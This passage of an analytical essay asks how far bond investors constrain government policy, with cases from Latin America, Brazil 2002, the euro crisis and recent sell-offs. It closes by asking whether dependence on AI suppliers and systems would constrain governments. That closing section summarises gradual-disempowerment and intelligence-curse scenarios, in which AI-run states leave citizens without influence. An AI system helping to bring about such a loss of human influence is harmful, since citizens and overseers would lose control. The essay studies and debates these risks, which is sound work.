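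Comelli and Perfeito Da Silva develop this second possibility in their recent paper, *Who the welfare state protects shapes a country’s financial openness*. They divided social spending in OECD countries from 1995 to 2019 into pensions, protection for people of working age (health, family and unemployment support) and investment in training and education. Countries that favoured pensions in their budgets kept tighter capital controls. Those that spent more on protecting and training workers had more open capital markets, as did countries with a lot of housing wealth.

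They explain this through bargaining power. Employers who can move money abroad gain power over workers, and unemployment benefits restore some of the workers' power. Training helps an economy compete on quality, so its government has less need to defend the exchange rate. Pensions do neither, because their recipients have already left the labour market. In a wider sample of 35 countries that includes large emerging economies, the share of the population that social assistance could reach mattered more than the amount spent. Uruguay built broad coverage and has kept its capital market open since the 1990s, while Chile, with a more segmented system, has repeatedly imposed capital controls.

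If this is right, the composition of welfare spending matters for capital mobility even though most bond investors ignore it. The welfare states in the older studies may also have survived partly because the governments that opened early were those whose welfare states could best withstand open markets. If so, a government with a weaker welfare state could not expect the same result.

But these are correlations, and history may explain much of them. The group with the tightest controls is made up of post-communist countries with pension-heavy welfare states. When they began to liberalise in the 1990s, they were poorer than Western Europe and had ageing populations and young financial markets. Any of these could explain both their emphasis on pensions and their tight capital controls. The Nordic and continental countries, which have the broadest social investment, had mostly removed their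 controls by the time the data begin.

The order of events within each country would be more informative. If governments typically expanded unemployment protection and training a few years before they lifted capital controls, that would support the bargaining explanation. If they lifted the controls first, the older idea that governments compensate citizens for openness would fit better. Expanded protection in either order would be hard for the convergence writers to explain.

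## When lenders fear default or uncontrolled borrowing

Mosley's cost argument depends on default being very unlikely, as it was for most of the governments discussed so far. In the earlier illustration, tracking one more policy was worth 500 times as much to a fund when the yearly probability of default was 5% as when it was 0.01%. If the argument is right, investors should watch many more policies once default becomes plausible, and governments should be constrained on more of them.

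### What lenders to risky governments look at

In *Governments and the Markets*, Mosley predicts that investors in emerging markets who worry about default also consider which parties govern, how governments divide their spending and what supply-side policies they adopt. She tested this with simple statistics, credit ratings and her second round of interviews, and found that emerging markets varied but generally faced a broader constraint than rich countries.

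The interviews took place in October 1998, two months after Russia defaulted. Investors who had just lost money there had good reason to say that they studied a wide range of indicators. The breadth of their answers may therefore partly reflect the timing of the interviews rather than how investors assess emerging markets in general.

Letters from before the First World War don't have this problem, since the bankers who wrote them weren't answering a researcher's questions. Mosley read the correspondence of N M Rothschild, the London bank that handled over a quarter of the foreign securities sold to the public there between 1865 and 1914. The London partners wrote to their Paris cousins almost daily. They discussed the risk of lending to Russia in 1906, Japan's public finances, and whether Brazil's plan to support the price of coffee would succeed. The price of coffee isn't a headline indicator,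 but Brazil earned much of its foreign income from coffee, so a failed plan could have affected repayment.

The Rothschilds, however, had more reason to study coffee than someone who bought £500 of the bonds, because a bank that sold a government's loan to the public put its reputation behind the loan. The partners could question the borrower's envoys in person. Mosley also found that security interests, competition between banks and governments' modest ambitions all limited the bankers' influence.

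### Social spending in Latin America

If investors constrained risky governments broadly, opening capital markets should have reduced these governments' social spending. Kaufman and Segura-Ubiergo (2001), in *Globalization, Domestic Politics, and Social Spending in Latin America*, tested this in 14 Latin American countries from 1973 to 1997, which includes the region's 1980s debt crisis. They related yearly changes in spending on social security, health and education to trade and to an index of how freely capital could cross borders.

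Trade had the clearest effect. When trade rose by 10% of GDP and stayed there, social spending eventually fell by about $31 per person, compared with a regional average of $255. Opening the capital market had no consistent effect of its own. Kaufman and Segura-Ubiergo suggest that employers who compete with imports lobby against the payroll taxes that finance welfare, while holders of liquid assets worry more about the economy as a whole. This resembles Mosley's account of rich countries, but it comes from a region where several governments had stopped paying their creditors.

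Trade reduced spending more where capital markets were more open. The estimates imply that the same increase in trade cut spending by about $2 per person where capital market openness was 20 on a 100-point index, and by $41 where it was 90. The result was reliable for spending per person but not for spending as a share of GDP. It probably reflects the bargaining power of firms that can move production abroad, so it provides little evidence about bondholders.

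These regressions hold total government spending constant, so a cut in welfare would not show up as an effect of capital openness if investors had forced the government to shrink its whole budget. The finding is therefore good evidence that capital openness did not lead governments to cut welfare in particular, which is what a narrow constraint implies, but weak evidence that citizens lost nothing.

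The cuts fell mainly on social security, which is mostly pensions. Trade had no reliable effect on health and education, and open capital markets were associated with a larger budget share for both. Glatzer and Rueschemeyer, in *An Introduction to the Problem*, report that Garrett and David Nickerson found capital mobility and public spending rising together across middle-income countries. Neither result fits well with the idea that markets constrain spending broadly. But both studies measure openness, and a government can have an open capital market without needing to borrow in a given year.

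### When dollars are scarce

Daniela Campello, a Brazilian political scientist, bases her explanation on this need for investors' money. For example, a country that earns $50bn a year from commodity exports but needs $60bn for imports and foreign debt payments has to attract $10bn from investors. If commodity prices rise by 20%, it no longer needs their money, and a president who offends them loses much less.

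In *The Politics of Market Discipline in Latin America*, Campello challenges the view that markets always constrain the left in emerging economies broadly and severely. She finds that markets have the most influence when dollars are scarce and very little when dollars are plentiful. *Investors' "Vote" in Presidential Elections* describes the model behind Campello (2015), in which investors react badly to a left victory, especially when economic prospects are poor, and their reaction pushes the new government's programme towards what they prefer.

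Her article *The Politics of Financial Booms and Crises* examines why some presidents elected in Latin America from 1978 to 2006 abandoned their campaign promises shortly after winning. These switches are useful evidence because, unlike a cautious budget, they break a promise on record. But a currency crisis also leaves a government with less money to spend, so investors may not have caused every switch.

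If Campello is right, the label "emerging market" is too crude to predict how constrained a government will be, because markets can constrain the same country tightly in one presidential term and leave it fairly free in the next.

Kaplan points out in *Globalization and Austerity Politics in Latin America* that left governments in the region also differed from each other. Hugo Chávez intervened heavily in Venezuela's economy, while Néstor Kirchner insisted on a budget surplus in Argentina. Argentina was in default when Kirchner took office in 2003, so he had few lenders to please and was not running the surplus in obedience to bondholders. But the default also meant that he could not have financed much of a deficit.

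### Brazil in 2002

Investors demanded much higher yields on Brazil's bonds before the presidential election of October 2002, when they feared a left victory and the country needed their money. In March, Brazil's dollar bonds yielded about 7 percentage points more than US Treasuries. By late September, with Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party well ahead in the polls, the gap was about 24 points. If bondholders expected to recover 40% of what they were owed in a default, that gap implied a yearly default probability of roughly 40%, up from 12% in March.

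Investors had reason to worry about Lula because his party had earlier talked of renegotiating the debt. They were also worried by Argentina's default in December 2001, and corporate scandals in the United States had made them avoid risk generally. But Brazil's spread rose much more than those of most other emerging markets, so these shared causes can't explain the whole increase.

The fear also made the debt harder to repay, because much of it was in dollars or linked to the dollar. If a government has debt of 55% of GDP and 40% of that debt is linked to the dollar, a 50% rise in the price of the dollar increases the debt by 11% of GDP (55 × 0.4 × 0.5) without any new spending. In Brazil, the dollar rose from about 2.3 reais in the spring to nearly 4 in October.

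On 22 June, Lula published a "Letter to the Brazilian People" in which he promised to respect contracts and to keep the primary surplus (revenue minus non-interest spending) large enough to stop the debt from growing. The spread kept rising for three more months. In August the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Brazil $30bn, but it held back $24bn until 2003 and made that money conditional on the next president aiming for a primary surplus of 3.75% of GDP. The agreement didn't produce lasting calm in the markets either.

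The spread began a lasting fall only after Lula had won and started to act. He appointed a former BankBoston executive to run the central bank, which raised its interest rate to 26.5%. His government raised the target for the primary surplus to 4.25% of GDP, and in 2003 it passed a constitutional amendment that made civil servants' pensions less generous. By the end of that year, the spread was under 5 percentage points. Low American interest rates also helped by making investors keener on emerging markets in general.

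Lula kept his promises on contracts and the surplus, along with much of his social programme. In October 2003 he launched Bolsa Família, which pays poor families who send their children to school and have them vaccinated, and over the following years he raised the minimum wage considerably faster than prices. He had raised the surplus target by half a percent of GDP, about what Bolsa Família came to cost each year. The need to reassure investors therefore constrained him substantially, but mostly in the size of the surplus rather than in how he could use the rest of the budget.

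The pension amendment is the exception, since it cut a specific benefit that the Workers' Party had long defended. Investors welcomed it, but this doesn't show that they objected to the pensions themselves, because civil servants' pensions were a large and growing part of the deficit. Brazil in 2002 is therefore strong evidence that default risk makes market constraints stronger, but only moderate evidence that it extends them to more policies.

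### Investors' reactions to Chinese loans

Liu and Mosley (2025), in *Investor Reactions to New Sovereign Obligations*, test whether investors in risky governments' bonds consider who lent the money and for what purpose, as well as the total debt. They collected reports in Bloomberg News and the *Financial Times* of Chinese loans to emerging-market governments and removed those that came within a week of an election, a rating change or other important news, which left 62 reports of new loans. They matched each borrower with a similar country that had never been the subject of such a report, and compared the two countries' spreads on dollar bonds over 20 trading days before and after the news.

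The borrower's spread rose by about 5 basis points within a few days. Loans for projects such as railways had hardly any effect. Loans for the government's general budget or for emergency cash raised the spread, and so did news of emergency loans that China had made earlier. Reports of World Bank loans had no effect, though only nine reports were usable.

Investors seem to have paid attention to the composition of debt, as the cost argument predicts for risky borrowers. The reaction was also limited to governments rated below investment grade. But only 11 of the reports concerned safer borrowers, too few to show that investors would have ignored the same loan to a safer government. The results for emergency loans come from four cases and those for budget loans from eight, so a single country in trouble could account for much of either result.

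Investors did not react to loans above $5bn or to loans worth more than 10% of the borrower's GDP. If they were studying each loan carefully, its size should have mattered a great deal. Liu and Mosley suggest that investors treat news of a loan as a rough signal, since a government that takes emergency cash from China may be unable to get it elsewhere or unwilling to accept the IMF's terms. On this reading, investors in risky bonds use more kinds of information than investors in safe ones, but they still take shortcuts and use the information only to judge the chance of default.

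An increase of 5 basis points is also small for these borrowers, whose spreads are often several hundred basis points. Investors can take a loan's purpose into account without raising its interest rate enough to deter the government.

### Lenders who write conditions

Bond traders can only choose a price or refuse to buy, but an official lender, such as the IMF or another government, can also list the policies it wants and release the money in stages as the borrower adopts them. Glatzer and Rueschemeyer therefore treat these loan conditions separately from the movement of private capital. They think the mature welfare states of northwestern Europe were protected partly because they managed their finances well enough not to need the IMF.

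The euro crisis brought official conditions to Western Europe. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF negotiated them with Greece, Ireland and Portugal as part of loan programmes. Italy had no programme, but on 5 August 2011 its prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, received a confidential letter from the European Central Bank's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and its president-designate, Mario Draghi. An Italian newspaper published the letter the following month.

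Trichet and Draghi asked the Italian government to balance its budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned. They also asked it to let firms negotiate wages and working conditions themselves, review the rules on hiring and dismissal, and bring forward the rise in the retirement age for women in the private sector. The European Central Bank began buying Italian bonds three days later.

Mosley's cost argument can partly explain this detail. The bank eventually held about €100bn of Italian bonds, so even an expensive study of Italian labour law would have cost little compared with the money at risk. Officials also thought Italian wages needed to become more flexible because Italy had no currency of its own to devalue. They could ask for more than traders could because Italy badly needed the bank to buy its bonds.

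Trichet and Draghi presented their requests as necessary to restore investors' confidence, which would mean they were passing on what bond investors wanted. Bond prices give little support for this. Italy's ten-year yield fell from above 6% to about 5% in August, but that was when the central bank started buying Italian bonds. In September, the Italian parliament allowed firms and unions to agree exceptions to national wage contracts and dismissal rules. By November the yield was above 7%. Investors may have thought the law was too weak, or they may not have cared about it and instead feared that Italy would default or leave the euro.

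Official loans with conditions do not always bring private lenders back, either. Liu and Mosley cite a study of IMF programmes which found that private capital followed those worth less than 5% of GDP, but not the largest.

A narrow fear of default can thus lead to a broad constraint on policy. Investors stop lending because they doubt they will be repaid, and the government turns to an official lender, which asks for changes to pensions and labour law. It makes little practical difference to the government that traders never asked for these changes, but this is important for the theory because the conditions depend on the official lender's beliefs, and a different lender might have asked for something else.

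### Five sell-offs in rich countries

Investors have also sold off the bonds of several rich countries heavily since 2022, but all of these governments have still been able to borrow from private lenders. The table gives approximate figures.

| Episode | Announcement | Move in yields | What came before the calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 2022 | Tax cuts worth £45bn a year by 2026–27, without an official forecast | 30-year yield from 3.8% to 5% in four trading days | Bank of England purchases, then reversal of most of the tax cuts |
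| Germany, March 2025 | Looser debt limit for defence and a €500bn infrastructure fund | 10-year yield from 2.5% to 2.8% in a day | No reversal; yields eased in April as investors fled American tariffs |
| United States, April 2025 | Tariffs on nearly all trading partners | 10-year yield from 4% to 4.5% in a week | Pause of most tariffs, then reassurance about the central bank |
| France, August–October 2025 | Confidence vote over €44bn of savings, then a prime minister's resignation | Spread over Germany from 70 to above 85 basis points | Suspension of a pension reform, which kept the government in office |
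| Japan, January 2026 | Early election and a promise to suspend the sales tax on food | 40-year yield up by more than 25 basis points in a day, to above 4% | Finance minister's appeal for calm |

Investors might have reacted to how much these governments wanted to borrow, what they wanted the money for, or doubts about whether anyone was in control of the budget. One way to separate these explanations is to estimate how far yields would have moved if investors cared only about the amount, then compare that with the actual move. Peppel-Srebrny's estimate of 13 basis points for each percentage point of GDP in expected deficits allows a rough comparison. Because the estimate is imprecise, only a large gap suggests that investors were reacting to more than the amount.

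Germany fits the estimate best. Its infrastructure fund comes to about 1% of GDP a year over twelve years. If investors expected defence to add another 1 to 1.5%, the estimate implies that yields would rise by 26 to 33 basis points, and they rose by about 30. Peppel-Srebrny found that borrowing to invest lowered yields, but investors gave Germany no visible discount even though much of the money would pay for railways and bridges.

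Fear of default probably explains little of the rise in German yields. German shares and the euro rose on the same day, and yields also rose in other euro-area countries that had announced no plans of their own. Investors seem to have expected faster growth, higher interest rates and a larger supply of bonds. The government went ahead despite the higher yields, and parliament approved the plan within three weeks. With debt of about 62% of GDP, a lasting rise in yields of 0.3 percentage points would eventually cost Germany just under 0.2% of GDP a year.

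In Britain, the tax cuts were worth about 1.8% of GDP a year, which implies a rise of about 23 basis points. The 30-year yield rose by about 120 basis points. Much of the difference came from pension funds that had borrowed to buy gilts. A fund might buy £100 of 30-year gilts with £25 of its own money and £75 of borrowed money. When the yield rises by one percentage point, the gilts lose about £16, and the fund's stake drops to £9. Its lenders ask for more security, so it sells gilts to raise cash, which lowers the price again and forces other funds to sell.

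Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to such forced selling. That accounts for perhaps 60 of the 120 basis points and leaves about 35 for everything else. Yields were rising around the world that week, and the Bank had just announced that it would start selling gilts. Part of the remainder probably reflects doubt about who was in control, since the government had sidelined its official forecaster and dismissed the Treasury's most senior civil servant.

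The composition of the British package mattered less than one might think. Investors sold British bonds in response to lower taxes on companies and high earners, the kind of programme they supposedly like. This is good evidence that bondholders do not reward pro-market policy when borrowing pays for it. Gilts had not collapsed two weeks earlier, on 8 September, when Truss announced support for energy bills that would cost more than the tax cuts in its first months. But that support was temporary, so investors may have viewed the resulting deficit differently.

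The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September, which dealt with the forced selling. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point in a day, although the government had not yet withdrawn any of its plans. The yield rose again as the end of the purchases approached. On 17 October a new chancellor reversed most of the tax cuts, which eased at least some of investors' original worry, and the yield fell by about 40 basis points.

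### Prices that moved without new borrowing

The gap between French and German government bond yields narrowed in October 2025 after France suspended a pension reform, although it would have been expected to widen if investors were reacting mainly to pension policy. In August François Bayrou, the prime minister, had called a confidence vote on his plans to save about €44bn, or 1.5% of GDP. He lost it in September. His successor, Sébastien Lecornu, resigned in early October, hours after naming his cabinet, and the spread rose above 85 basis points. President Emmanuel Macron reappointed him a few days later. On 14 October Lecornu persuaded the Socialists to tolerate his government by suspending the reform, which was raising the retirement age from 62 to 64, and the spread fell to about 80 points or less.

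If investors had wanted the higher retirement age for its own sake, the suspension should have raised the spread. The government estimated that the suspension would cost €0.4bn in 2026 and €1.8bn in 2027. Even the 2027 cost, 0.06% of GDP, would justify a rise of less than one basis point. Investors apparently accepted this small cost in return for a government that could pass a budget. They may still have disliked the suspension, but less than the prospect of another government collapse.

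The amount of expected borrowing can explain most of the earlier rise. If Bayrou's savings had been certain before the vote and impossible after it, deficits would have been 1.5 points larger and yields about 19 basis points higher. Investors already doubted the plan, so its defeat should have raised yields by somewhat less, as it did. France therefore fits a narrow constraint reasonably well, although anyone forecasting the deficit had to follow each development in parliament.

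The American case fits this pattern badly. Tariffs are supply-side policy, and they bring in revenue, which should reduce the deficit. The ten-year Treasury yield fell at first, as investors expected slower growth, but then rose by half a percentage point in a week while shares and the dollar fell. Investors normally buy Treasuries when they are frightened, which lowers yields. Fear that tariffs would raise prices probably explains only a little of the rise, because yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also rose sharply.

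Hedge funds that had borrowed to hold Treasuries had to sell some of them, much as the British pension funds had. Foreign investors may also have begun to doubt American policy-making in general, after Donald Trump announced very large tariffs under emergency powers and changed them within days. On 9 April he paused most of the tariffs for 90 days and said he had been watching the bond market. Yields kept rising for two more days, but fell later in the month after he said he had no intention of dismissing the chair of the Federal Reserve.

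The evidence can't show how much each of these causes contributed. If forced selling explains most of the move, then the move is weak evidence about which policies investors watch. But if the main cause was a general loss of trust, a policy with little connection to the budget raised borrowing costs in the safest large bond market, which could not happen if markets strictly constrained only a few headline indicators.

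Japan is the clearest case of 2026 so far. Suspending the sales tax on food would cost about 0.8% of GDP a year, which implies a rise in yields of 10 basis points. Yields on very long-term bonds rose by more than 25 basis points in a day. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not explained how she would replace the revenue, and few investors trade these bonds, so a few sellers can move prices a lot. Takaichi's party won a landslide in February, and in the following week long-term yields stayed below their January peak.

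### Doubt about who is in control

The amount of borrowing can explain most of the move in Germany and France but only part of it in Britain and Japan. None of the five cases shows investors objecting to what a government wanted to buy, though in Britain and America they may well have objected to how the government made decisions.

This kind of objection doesn't fit neatly into either a narrow or a broad constraint. If investors charge more when a government ignores its forecaster or threatens its central bank, they are watching something besides inflation and the deficit. But a left-wing or right-wing government could satisfy them without changing its policy on welfare or labour law. It would have to publish a forecast, leave the central bank alone and show that it can get a budget through parliament.

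However, the requirement is not politically neutral, because independent forecasts and slow procedures burden a government that wants large changes quickly more than one that wants to leave things as they are. A party that wants to direct the central bank can't satisfy investors by following the usual procedure, because its policy is to change that procedure.

### Policies that caused no sell-off

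Researchers and journalists study these five episodes because yields jumped, so the episodes can't show how often investors ignore policy. Suppose rich countries announced 2,000 significant measures on tax, welfare, labour and spending over five years, and ten of those measures caused a sell-off. Someone who examined only those ten would find that markets reacted every time, even though they reacted to just 0.5% of all the measures.

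Bond markets can react little even to large deficits. In July 2025 the United States enacted a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the ten-year yield hardly moved that week. Investors had been expecting the law for months, so much of the reaction may have come earlier. In December 2021 Spain tightened its rules on temporary contracts and reversed part of its 2012 labour reform, and its bond spread over Germany barely changed. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the European Central Bank was buying Spanish bonds at the time and employers had agreed to the reform.

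A fairer test would list announcements before looking at prices, as Mosley and colleagues did with 47 reforms and de Jong did with Dutch budget news. It would also have to include governments with different levels of default risk, because a sample of only safe borrowers can't show whether investors consider more indicators when default becomes possible.

Any such list would leave out plans that ministers dropped for fear of a sell-off. One documented lasting effect of the Truss episode is a law that Britain's new Labour government passed in 2024. It requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess any major permanent tax or spending change, whether or not the Treasury asks for it, but does not restrict what the money is for.

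## Whether dependence on AI systems would constrain governments narrowly or broadly

A government that has to borrow must take some account of what lenders want. It also needs its citizens, who pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its armies and vote. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that as machines take over more of citizens' work, governments will depend less on citizens and more on AI systems and the companies that supply them. No government is in that position yet, so most claims about it are inferences. The bond market is a useful comparison because researchers have measured how many policies a government's dependence on lenders affects.

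### Governments that need their citizens less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states which no longer depend on their citizens' labour will have little incentive to keep them represented. AI could also give states far more influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the end point of their political scenario as an effective state that AI systems govern and citizens cannot take part in. Kulveit and colleagues don't think it would be enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend.

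*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares states that depend on AI systems to countries that live off oil. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gets a return on what it spends on schools and courts, but one that lives off an oilfield gets much less. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would rely mainly on taxing the companies that own or use them. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when rich countries' revenues look more like those of the oil states.

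Jedlička objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out conflict and collective action, although people who expect to lose their leverage can strike, vote or demand new laws while they still have it. Tom Davidson similarly asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why societies couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. He adds that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the systems reliably do what people want, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

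The historical part of the argument is also uncertain. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* agrees that industrialisation gave citizens unusual leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but notes that scholars have no single accepted theory of which development caused democracy. If votes and courts protect citizens more than their tax payments do, losing wages as a tax base would weaken citizens less than the oil comparison implies. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for their contrast to prove that good institutions prevent the curse. Drago and Laine themselves say that the pull of incentives is not absolute.

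Drago and Laine also cite a closer comparison, from research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which leads rulers to provide welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people for long, since a government with advanced AI could spot threats early and put down uprisings with cheap drones.

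The comparison is also relevant to how broad the constraint would be, although Drago and Laine don't use it that way. A company that buys oil wants delivery at the agreed price and has little reason to care whether the seller builds clinics. Two governments that depended equally on oil buyers could therefore treat their citizens very differently. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have similar freedom only if those companies asked for as little. If they also wanted a say over labour law, schools and policing, the government would have to please them on all of these.

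None of these works appears to address whether the constraint is more likely to be narrow or broad. They are mainly about how much leverage citizens would lose. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario covers the economy, culture and politics, but even if citizens lost influence over all three, whoever gained it might use it to shape only two or three policies.

### What kept the bond-market constraint narrow

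Few policies affected the yields that investors demanded from safe countries, because investors could lose money mainly through inflation or default and because studying a policy in detail usually cost more than it was worth. When investors did object to a policy, a government that cared enough about it could keep it and pay the higher yield. The official lenders of the euro crisis, who had much more at stake and whose borrowers could not borrow elsewhere, set detailed conditions on pensions and labour law.

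| | Bond investors in a safe country | Supplier of an AI system | AI system that handles decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for objecting to a policy | Loss of money through inflation or default | Anything its owners, staff or customers dislike | Anything its training or instructions count against |
| Cost of covering one more policy | Usually more than it is worth | Low, if training makes the model refuse the task | Almost nothing, since it already handles the case |
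| What the government can do | Pay a higher yield | Change supplier or go without | Overrule the system, if it still has the staff |

The entries for bond investors are based on decades of research, those for suppliers on one well-documented dispute, and those for AI systems in administration almost entirely on inference.

### Investors who use AI to read policy

AI may change governments' dependence on bond markets before it changes their dependence on anything else, because a language model can summarise a foreign labour law very cheaply. In the earlier illustration, following one policy cost a fund £30,000 a year and was worthwhile only if the yearly probability of default was above 0.5%. If AI cut the cost to £300, the threshold would drop to 0.005%, and the fund would have reason to follow policies in almost every country.

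For the safest governments, this would still make little difference to the price. If a law raises the probability of default by a tenth, from 0.01% to 0.011%, the yield rises by 0.06 basis points, again assuming a 60% loss in a default. Twenty such laws would add only 1.2 basis points.

Making laws cheaper for investors to read would matter more for a government with a default probability of 0.3% than for one with a probability of 5%, whose policies investors already had good reason to study. At the old cost, investors would have ignored the safer government's labour law. Once they can read it for £300, each law that raises the default probability by a tenth adds 1.8 basis points to the government's borrowing rate, and twenty such laws add 36. With debt of 100% of GDP, that would eventually cost the government 0.36% of GDP a year. The constraint on any single law would be weak, but it would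 apply to many laws.

This probably overstates the effect of AI, since funds could already share the cost of research by buying it from rating agencies and research firms. On the other hand, it leaves out inflation risk, which is not tiny in safe countries. If an AI system could reliably predict that a wage law would add 0.1 percentage points to inflation for the life of a ten-year bond, the bond's yield should rise by about 10 basis points before any statistic showed the effect. The government could still keep the law and offset its effect on prices in other ways, so investors would be reacting to the same kinds of loss as before, only earlier.

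An AI system could also read a law correctly and still misjudge whether to buy or sell. *BondBERT* (2025) describes a language model that scores news by whether it is good or bad for British government bonds. Models trained on news about shares tended to get the direction wrong. Strong growth, for example, usually helps shares but can lower bond prices, because investors expect higher interest rates. *BondBERT* matched bond price movements better than the three tools it was compared with, but another language model generated its training labels, which may not capture what a bond specialist knows.

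A model can learn from past prices which way news will move a market only if prices moved consistently after similar news. They did so after inflation and budget news, but not in Mosley and colleagues' test of 47 labour and tax reforms. An AI system trained on past market reactions may therefore learn the same narrow focus that human investors had.

*Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) tested whether language-model agents reading the European Central Bank's press conferences could help explain market volatility afterwards. The more the agents disagreed, the higher measured volatility tended to be. The correlation was 0.53 for two-year interest rates and 0.46 for ten-year rates, so the agents' disagreement accounts for about 28% and 21% of the variation. The result is fairly strong, but it concerns monetary policy, which bond investors have always followed closely.

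AI might also broaden the constraint by making investors agree. If most of them use similar models that all rate a labour law as bad for bonds, most will want to sell at the same time. Jedlička discusses a related idea that economists call performativity, in which a model of the economy helps to create what it describes. A shared belief that strict dismissal rules are bad for bonds could raise borrowing costs for governments with such rules, even if the rules had no effect on repayment. Funds that noticed the mistake could profit by buying the bonds, which would limit the effect but might not remove it quickly.

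No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether government bond yields respond to more kinds of policy now that investors use language models.

### Suppliers that set terms of use

A government that rents an AI system must accept the supplier's terms of use or negotiate different ones. The best-documented dispute over such terms is between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account from a court petition. By that account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and in September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous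 warfare.

The department would not accept those two either. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports the department's position that private vendors should not dictate how it uses technology it has acquired. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label governments had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

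By the end of the negotiations the constraint was narrow, covering two uses out of everything the department does, but for different reasons than in the bond market. Anthropic said it considered the two uses unsafe, and its objection did not depend on losing money from them. The same reasoning could cover any activity a supplier considers harmful. The earlier policy did contain more restrictions, but bargaining with a very large customer shortened the list.

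The cost of monitoring did little to limit the list, because a supplier can train a model to refuse a task and need not watch anyone afterwards, whereas a bondholder has to find out about a policy before reacting to it. The largest difference is that the department does not seem to have had the option of paying a higher fee for the two uses, while a bond investor will usually lend for almost anything at a high enough yield.

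When AI suppliers compete, a government refused by one can switch to another, so the refusal can hinder the government without stopping it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that when Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026, she wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". The Pentagon could then avoid Anthropic's terms by moving to another supplier. Moving would probably have been difficult, since Claude was reportedly "deeply embedded" in military systems and the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran.

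How much competition helps depends on whether suppliers object to the same things. Suppose a government is considering 20 controversial uses, and each supplier prohibits 30% of them. If two suppliers choose independently, the number of uses they both prohibit will average 1.8. With five suppliers, the number they all prohibit drops to 0.05. But if every supplier copies the same list, the government faces six prohibitions however many suppliers there are. Suppliers probably resemble each other to some extent, because they compete for the same staff and face similar legal risks.

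Governments can also use the law against a supplier. Hegseth proposed invoking the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A government that borrows abroad has no comparable way to make foreign investors lend. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the supply risk designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but that the Defense Department was free to choose any AI vendor it liked.

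A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could fear Anthropic would redesign Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

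Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

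Neither ruling obliges the department to keep a supplier whose terms it dislikes. If the appeals ruling stands, a company that restricts military uses also risks losing business with other defence contractors, which gives all suppliers a reason to impose few restrictions. The American government therefore seems able to limit this kind of constraint to a few uses, at least while it can choose among several suppliers.

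Most other governments are in a weaker position. A country with no large AI company of its own can't compel a foreign supplier to serve it, and is too small a customer to have much leverage. The supplier's home government could also press the company to add or remove terms. Suppliers could therefore probably constrain a small country more than the American dispute suggests.

Such a country could own a model or run an openly published one on its own computers. A supplier can't withdraw a model that the government already holds, though the model may still refuse some tasks because of its training. A government that rejects a supplier's terms would then have to use its own model, which may be worse. If the difference in quality is small, the supplier can ask for little. The supplier's power also depends on whether it can control the model after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor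 access to models deployed in national security systems, so it could set limits beforehand but couldn't change the model once the department was using it.

This dispute became public because negotiations failed. A ministry that accepts a supplier's restrictions without complaint, or never proposes a use because it expects a refusal, leaves no court record. The number of uses governments have given up therefore can't be determined from known disputes, and the same problem arises in counting the policies that finance ministers drop for fear of investors.

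### AI systems that carry out administration

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also includes AI inside government. Ministers might still sign laws while AI systems advise on what to pass, draft the text and apply it to individual cases. The constraint could then be very broad, because a system that handles every application for a benefit, permit or visa can affect all of them without extra work to find out about each one.

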